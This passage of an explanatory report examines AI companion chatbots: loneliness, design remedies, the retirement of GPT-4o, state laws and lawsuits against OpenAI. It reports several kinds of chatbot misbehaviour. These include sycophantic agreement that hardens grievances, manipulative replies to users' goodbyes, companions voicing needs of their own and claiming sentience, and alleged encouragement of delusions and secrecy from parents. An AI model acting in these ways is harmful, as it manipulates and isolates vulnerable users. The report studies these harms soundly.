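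When it's doubtful whether an influence is good for someone, permanence is a reason to be more careful. The shy man can leave the chess club whenever he likes. The angry woman could delete the app tonight, but her sister may have given up on her, and she can't get back the months they might have spent together with their father. The widow's neighbour may have moved away, and at 84 she has less time to find new friends. Permanent changes aren't always harmful, and some, such as learning to read, are usually good.

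### Is loneliness a useful signal?

Companions might also do harm by relieving loneliness. Bloom (2025), in *A.I. Is About to Solve Loneliness. That’s a Problem*, argues that loneliness is a discomfort people need. Each of the argument's four premises is open to objection.

**Loneliness prompts people to seek company.** Bloom, a psychologist, follows the neuroscientist John Cacioppo in comparing it to hunger, thirst and pain. Isolation was dangerous for most of human history, so the pain of loneliness was useful. De Freitas and colleagues also describe loneliness as a state that motivates people to seek social connection. But Guingrich and Graziano suggest that some people lose this motivation after being lonely for a long time, in which case the pain continues without prompting them to seek company.

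Companions dull the signal of loneliness, but so far they seem to do this only briefly, since most of the longer trials found no lasting change. Bloom is mainly worried about future companions that could get rid of loneliness entirely. Still, brief relief could matter if it comes every evening, just when someone would otherwise have phoned a friend.

**People who feel less lonely may make less effort to find company.** Symons and Sanwoolu suggest that a chatbot might provide just enough stimulation to reduce the urge to seek people out, much as social media does just enough to offset boredom. There is little evidence for this. After a week in Guingrich and Graziano's trial, Replika users wanted company more than people who played word games did. Relief might even help people find company, because someone who feels calmer may find it easier to send an invitation.

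**The effort would have done them good.** Bloom thinks loneliness teaches people as well as pushing them to go out. A man whose friends are drifting away may wonder whether he talks about himself too much, but a flattering AI companion gives him no reason to wonder. Loneliness can also send people back to a bad partner, though, and some people can't act on it at all. Bloom accepts that it causes needless suffering for many elderly or cognitively impaired people, and thinks they should have AI companions.

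The argument is most convincing for people who could find company but settle for being comforted. The shy man could have become one of them if his AI companion had comforted him every evening and never mentioned the club. The argument is much less convincing for the widow, unless someone could bring visitors to her or take her out.

### The case for leaving people alone

All these tests encourage outsiders to second-guess a contented adult. Nobody asks people to justify other comforts that do nothing for their personal growth, such as detective novels or a dog that is always pleased to see them. Bloom thinks that refusing even to explore AI companionship could come to seem almost cruel, because there isn't enough money or staff to give every lonely person a sympathetic listener. Nautilus' *What's Wrong with Having an AI Friend?* (2025) introduces an interview with him by noting that not everyone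 can afford therapy or has loving friends or relatives to confide in.

For someone with no human alternative, an AI companion should be compared with isolation. The widow's companion looks poor compared with a devoted family, but so does a radio, and nobody would take her radio away. Even Symons and Sanwoolu concede that socially isolated people will probably be better off with artificial companions if the obstacles to human company can't be overcome.

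That condition matters because people can often overcome the obstacles. The widow's niece might visit if somebody rang her. But if the widow seems content, others have less reason to try. This is a reason to keep offering her company, but not to take away her AI companion or insist that she accept visitors.

Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues also suggest that an AI system could use sound arguments to challenge users for the sake of their long-term goals, if users want this. The shy man could ask his companion to keep encouraging him, and another user could ask only for conversation.

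The right to choose one's own comforts is a weaker defence of the angry woman's companion. She chose to have someone to talk to, but she couldn't consent to having her grievance hardened because she didn't know it was happening. Her sister had no choice in the matter.

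## Which changes in design or law could reduce the harm?

Each proposed change addresses only some of the ways a companion can cause harm. For example, a notice that a companion is a machine does not stop it from habitually agreeing with users, and a crisis hotline does not help someone who is slowly losing touch with her sister. The table lists six proposed changes, the process each is meant to interrupt, and a relevant experiment. Few of these experiments tested the proposed change itself.

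| Change | Process it targets | Relevant experiment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Less relationship-seeking | Growing attachment | Kirk and colleagues: warm and cold models |
| Less automatic agreement | Growing certainty | Ibrahim and colleagues: sycophantic and neutral chatbots |
| Plain farewells | Pressure to stay | De Freitas and colleagues: replies to a goodbye |
| Reminders that it is a machine | Anthropomorphism | Cheng and colleagues: advice labelled as human or AI |
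| Time limits | Social displacement | Zhao and colleagues: two weeks without AI |
| Referral to people | Social displacement | Cachia and colleagues: an app that suggests exercises |

### Less warmth and less agreement

In Kirk and colleagues' trial, people who used the cold models became less attached than people who used the warm ones. They relied on the model slightly less (by 3 points) and were slightly less comfortable telling it personal things (by 2 points), but they found it just as helpful.

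However, participants felt less understood. That may not matter much to a typical UK adult who is paid to chat, but it could matter to someone who uses a companion because nobody else listens. In De Freitas and colleagues' loneliness experiments, the formal assistant relieved loneliness only a quarter as much as the caring chatbot did.

Making a very warm companion slightly less warm could also backfire by increasing attachment, which was highest with the moderately warm model. The typical model released in 2025 was already somewhat less warm than that one, so reducing its warmth further should reduce attachment. Removing a chatbot's memory of earlier conversations looks like a poor remedy, since memory made little difference to attachment and users would lose the continuity.

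Developers may be able to make companions less agreeable without making them less warm. Cheng and colleagues found that agreement made people surer they were right in a dispute, while a warm style had no significant effect. A companion could tell the angry woman that caring for her father alone sounds exhausting, then ask how her sister might describe the arrangement. Ibrahim and colleagues' three-week trial gives some support for this approach, because people who used the neutral chatbot ended up slightly more satisfied with their social lives than people who used the sycophantic one.

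But most people who tried both kinds chose the sycophantic chatbot, so a company that makes its product less agreeable may lose users to one that doesn't. A chatbot that disputed every complaint would also be as uninformative as one that endorsed them all, and it could seriously harm someone describing real abuse.

Li and colleagues propose "disagreement policies", which would set out when a companion should validate, challenge or refuse. Their examples are mostly dangerous cases, such as delusions and eating disorders. It is harder to write a rule for a user's complaint about a sister, because no single reply is obviously wrong. Li and colleagues describe their proposed safety targets as provisional and not validated.

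### Letting people leave

Ending manipulative replies to users' goodbyes is probably the easiest change to make. Enjoyment did not explain why people in De Freitas and colleagues' experiment stayed longer after such replies, so users would lose little if companies dropped these tactics. The student app Flourish already works without them. The other five apps used them after only four exchanges, so the tactics were not a response to a long relationship.

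Competition might discourage some of the tactics. The needy and forceful replies put people off the app, and manipulative replies made people more inclined to criticise it to others. But the curiosity hook did not make people more likely to quit, so a company that tracked only its customer numbers would have no reason to remove it.

A rule about goodbyes would also not cover pressure earlier in the conversation. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026), an interview study, found that companions frequently expressed needs of their own, which made users feel responsible for them. One woman's companion constantly asked her for reassurance that she loved it. When another user complained about being tired of studying, the conversation turned to the companion's needs. De Freitas expects such appeals to work best on people who are already attached. The interviews are consistent with that, but they can't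 show how common the problem is.

*A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers who rely heavily on companions, recommends that a companion never express jealousy, neediness or distress when a user leaves. It also recommends giving users simple ways to delete memories or start again. A strict version of the first rule would restrict adults who enjoy writing stories with a jealous character, so it is easier to justify for minors or for apps that present the companion as a real partner.

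### Do reminders help?

Lawmakers have favoured reminders that the user is talking to a machine, assuming that people will become less attached if they remember that the companion feels nothing. The researchers Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo dispute this in an opinion paper from February 2026. According to UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*, they point out that people in relationships with chatbots generally know what they are talking to and become attached anyway. Some confide in a chatbot because it isn't human and won't judge them, and confiding tends to bring people closer.

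They also warn that reminders could hurt users. Someone who feels supported only by a companion may feel more alone when told that it isn't a person. In the most extreme case they describe, a young person who died by suicide had written in a final message about wanting to join the chatbot in its own reality. That message shows that the danger is conceivable, but not that reminders cause it.

Experiments suggest that reminding average users they are talking to an AI does little to reduce either its influence on them or the relief it gives from loneliness. In Cheng and colleagues' study, telling people that advice came from an AI didn't weaken its effect on them. In De Freitas and colleagues' loneliness experiments, people who knew that Jessie was a chatbot still felt less lonely after talking to it. Neither result comes from the people Laestadius and Campos-Castillo are worried about, who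 are isolated and have used the same companion for months.

Researchers also disagree about when reminders should appear. Li and colleagues think a single notice is not enough and want reminders during emotionally intense exchanges. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo think a reminder is most likely to cause distress when someone has come to the chatbot because they are lonely, and less likely in a calmer conversation. An experiment could randomly vary when regular users see the notice, then measure their distress and attachment. Reminders may be more useful after a chatbot has claimed to be sentient, because they would correct something the user had just read. Chatbots often made this claim in the delusional conversations that Moore and colleagues studied.

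### Time limits and referral to people

A time limit is meant to give users more time for the rest of their lives. The closest test of this idea is Zhao and colleagues' experiment, in which people who gave up AI assistants for two weeks became slightly less lonely. Two weeks after the ban ended, they also felt more competent and more in control of their lives than the comparison group (0.18 SD for each), although neither difference had been significant when the ban ended.

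Giving up AI differs from using it for less time, however. People who used ChatGPT for many minutes a day gained no more from the break than lighter users, so there is little reason to expect that cutting use from an hour to half an hour would bring half the benefit. These people also used AI mainly for productivity rather than companionship. A strict limit on a companion could end a conversation at two in the morning, when a distressed user has nobody else to talk to.

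Li and colleagues suggest that companions could help users connect with other people, for example by encouraging them to message a friend. Flourish, which makes similar suggestions, reduced loneliness slightly, though Cachia and colleagues didn't test the suggestions separately. Such suggestions are no burden to most users, but they may only remind the housebound widow that she has few friends left. To help her, a referral would have to lead to someone who can visit.

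### What happens when a familiar companion changes

Many of these remedies would change a companion that people already know. OpenAI's experience with GPT-4o, the default model in ChatGPT from May 2024 to August 2025, is the best-documented example. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, sets out the sequence from the company's own records and statements:

- **April 2025:** OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because its replies were too flattering or agreeable.
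- **August 2025:** OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, then restored it after users objected. It listed a reduction in "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance" among GPT-5's improvements.
- **September 2025:** The head of ChatGPT confirmed that the system could switch to another model in the middle of a sensitive or emotional conversation, whichever model the user had picked.
- **February 2026:** OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT, with about two weeks' notice.

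The September change shows a difficulty with this kind of protection. A user telling GPT-4o about a bereavement may suddenly get replies in a different style, just when the familiar one matters most to her. OpenAI later acknowledged that some users had preferred GPT-4o's conversational style and needed more time to adapt.

Some users described the loss as a bereavement. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) quotes one who wrote, "I am in full grief mode today", and wished for a chance to say goodbye. Wu collected 61,846 posts with the hashtag #keep4o and found that people valued the relationship they had built, but also doubted that the new models were adequate replacements and questioned how OpenAI had made the decision. An OpenAI employee's post hoping that GPT-4o "dies soon" probably upset users further.

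These posts show that the distress wasn't limited to apps sold as companions. They can't be used to estimate what share of users felt distressed, because a hashtag for keeping a model attracts people who want to keep it.

Smaller changes can also be upsetting. *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (2026) summarises the account of someone who had exchanged tens of thousands of messages with one companion over more than a year. After an update made it more distant, the user felt rejected and manipulated, despite knowing that it wasn't human, and stopped using it. The same change may protect a new user from becoming too attached.

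People who think of a companion as a person may suffer most when they lose it. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026) found that users who gave their companion a personal name and described it as a partner or relative often used the language of heartbreak to write about losing it, while those who treated it more like a service complained about lost functions. The researchers judged both attachment and grief from what people posted, so part of the link may reflect that some people write more emotionally than others.

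Users who try to move a companion to a new model can copy the persona and saved notes, but the new model will still phrase its replies differently. One person quoted in *My Boyfriend is AI* knew that others had succeeded, but found it "almost impossible to transfer them to GPT-5". Li and colleagues recommend treating a major personality change as a safety matter, with a public record of what has changed and support for users. Giving users notice, a chance to say goodbye and a way to export their notes seems sensible, but none of these studies tested whether these measures reduce distress. Making new companions less relationship-seeking from the start would avoid the problem, since nobody would have become attached to a warmer version.

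### What the laws require

California and New York have passed laws specifically about AI companions. The table compares the main duties in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) with those in New York's law, as published in the New York State Senate's *§ 1702. Notifications* (2025) and Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1701*.

| | California | New York |
| --- | --- | --- |
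| Telling users it is AI | Known minors, and anyone if a reasonable person could mistake it for a human | Everyone, at the start of a conversation, but no more than once a day |
| Repeated notices | Known minors, every three hours, with a suggestion to take a break | Everyone, every three hours |
| Suicide and self-harm | A protocol that includes referral to crisis services | A protocol that includes referral to crisis services |

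New York's law took effect on 5 November 2025, according to Nelson Mullins' *New York Laws “RAISE” the Bar in Addressing AI Safety*. California's followed in January 2026. Morrison Foerster's *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws* notes that only the attorney general can seek penalties in New York, whereas people in California can sue for themselves. They can claim at least $1,000 for each violation that injures them.

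California law defines a companion as any AI system that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations. It exempts bots used only for purposes such as customer service or productivity, so the definition probably includes general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT, which most people use when they seek company from AI.

These duties cover disclosure and crises but do little to address gradual influence. Suppose a woman talks to Replika for an hour every night. In New York, she gets one notice a day and never reaches the three-hour mark. In California, she may get no notice, because she could hardly mistake Replika for a person. A fifteen-year-old there with the same habit would be told that Replika is AI but would never see the suggestion to take a break. In all three cases, the company would meet these requirements even if the companion agreed with everything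 users wrote and pleaded with them to stay.

From July 2027, companies must also send California's Office of Suicide Prevention an annual report. It must include how many times they referred users to crisis services, but it doesn't have to cover how long people use companions or whether they become dependent on them.

California went further in September 2026. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, reports that the governor signed a set of bills to protect children online, including limits on chatbot sessions. These limits restrict the amount of use, which the earlier law addressed only through a suggested break, but they don't change what the chatbot says during the permitted time.

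Li and colleagues, using sources up to January 2026, found similar gaps in other rules. They judged existing rules to be stronger on privacy and transparency than on dependency and persuasion. The European Union's AI Act requires companies to tell people in some situations that they are dealing with AI, but has little that directly covers dependency. China's interim measures for generative AI concentrate on content. In the United States, guidance from the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer-protection agency, is relevant to companies that advertise a chatbot as a "therapist" or a "human-like friend".

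Gradual influence is hard to regulate partly because no single event marks it. A suicidal message can trigger a referral, and a set amount of use can trigger a notice, but there is no comparable trigger when a user becomes slightly surer that her sister is selfish. Li and colleagues suggest that companies could watch for patterns, such as sessions that grow longer or repeated statements that the companion is the user's only support, and could retest for sycophancy after each update. Unlike retesting, watching for patterns would require looking at users' conversations, and many people use companions because they feel private.

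### The lawsuits against OpenAI

On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI in their own state courts. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) explain in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the states coordinated the suits, which share long identical passages. Florida had brought a similar case in June.

The states mainly allege that OpenAI told the public, and parents in particular, that its products were safe when they were not. They say ChatGPT has encouraged delusions, given dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. They also accuse the company of collecting children's data without proper consent. No court has yet ruled on these claims.

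The states' complaints also address gradual influence, citing the sycophancy of some OpenAI models and their imitation of human emotion as evidence that the company worked to manipulate users and make them dependent. Arizona also alleges that ChatGPT encourages teenagers to share personal information with it and sometimes discourages them from telling parents or friends, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). Experiments show that agreement and warmth affect people, but the evidence that OpenAI intended to make users dependent is weaker, because GPT-4o's flattering update could have come from training on users' approval.

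OpenAI replied that it has "built industry-leading age-specific protections", including parental controls and break reminders. It added that no system can be perfect. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports that the company says it wants to work with states on policies for the whole AI industry, "not just one company".

Private plaintiffs are also suing. In the same week, the advocacy group Tech Justice Law and its partners filed four cases for people who say OpenAI's products harmed them, adding to about a dozen earlier ones. Another proposed class action concerns children's data.

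The states' allegations may all concern events before August 2026, when OpenAI introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers with stronger protections around subjects such as suicide and sexual conversations. The states say it is far from clear that this version is less dangerous. In October, Common Sense Media reported that some of the teen version's protections don't work as intended and urged OpenAI to restrict ChatGPT to adults until it can offer teenagers a safe product.
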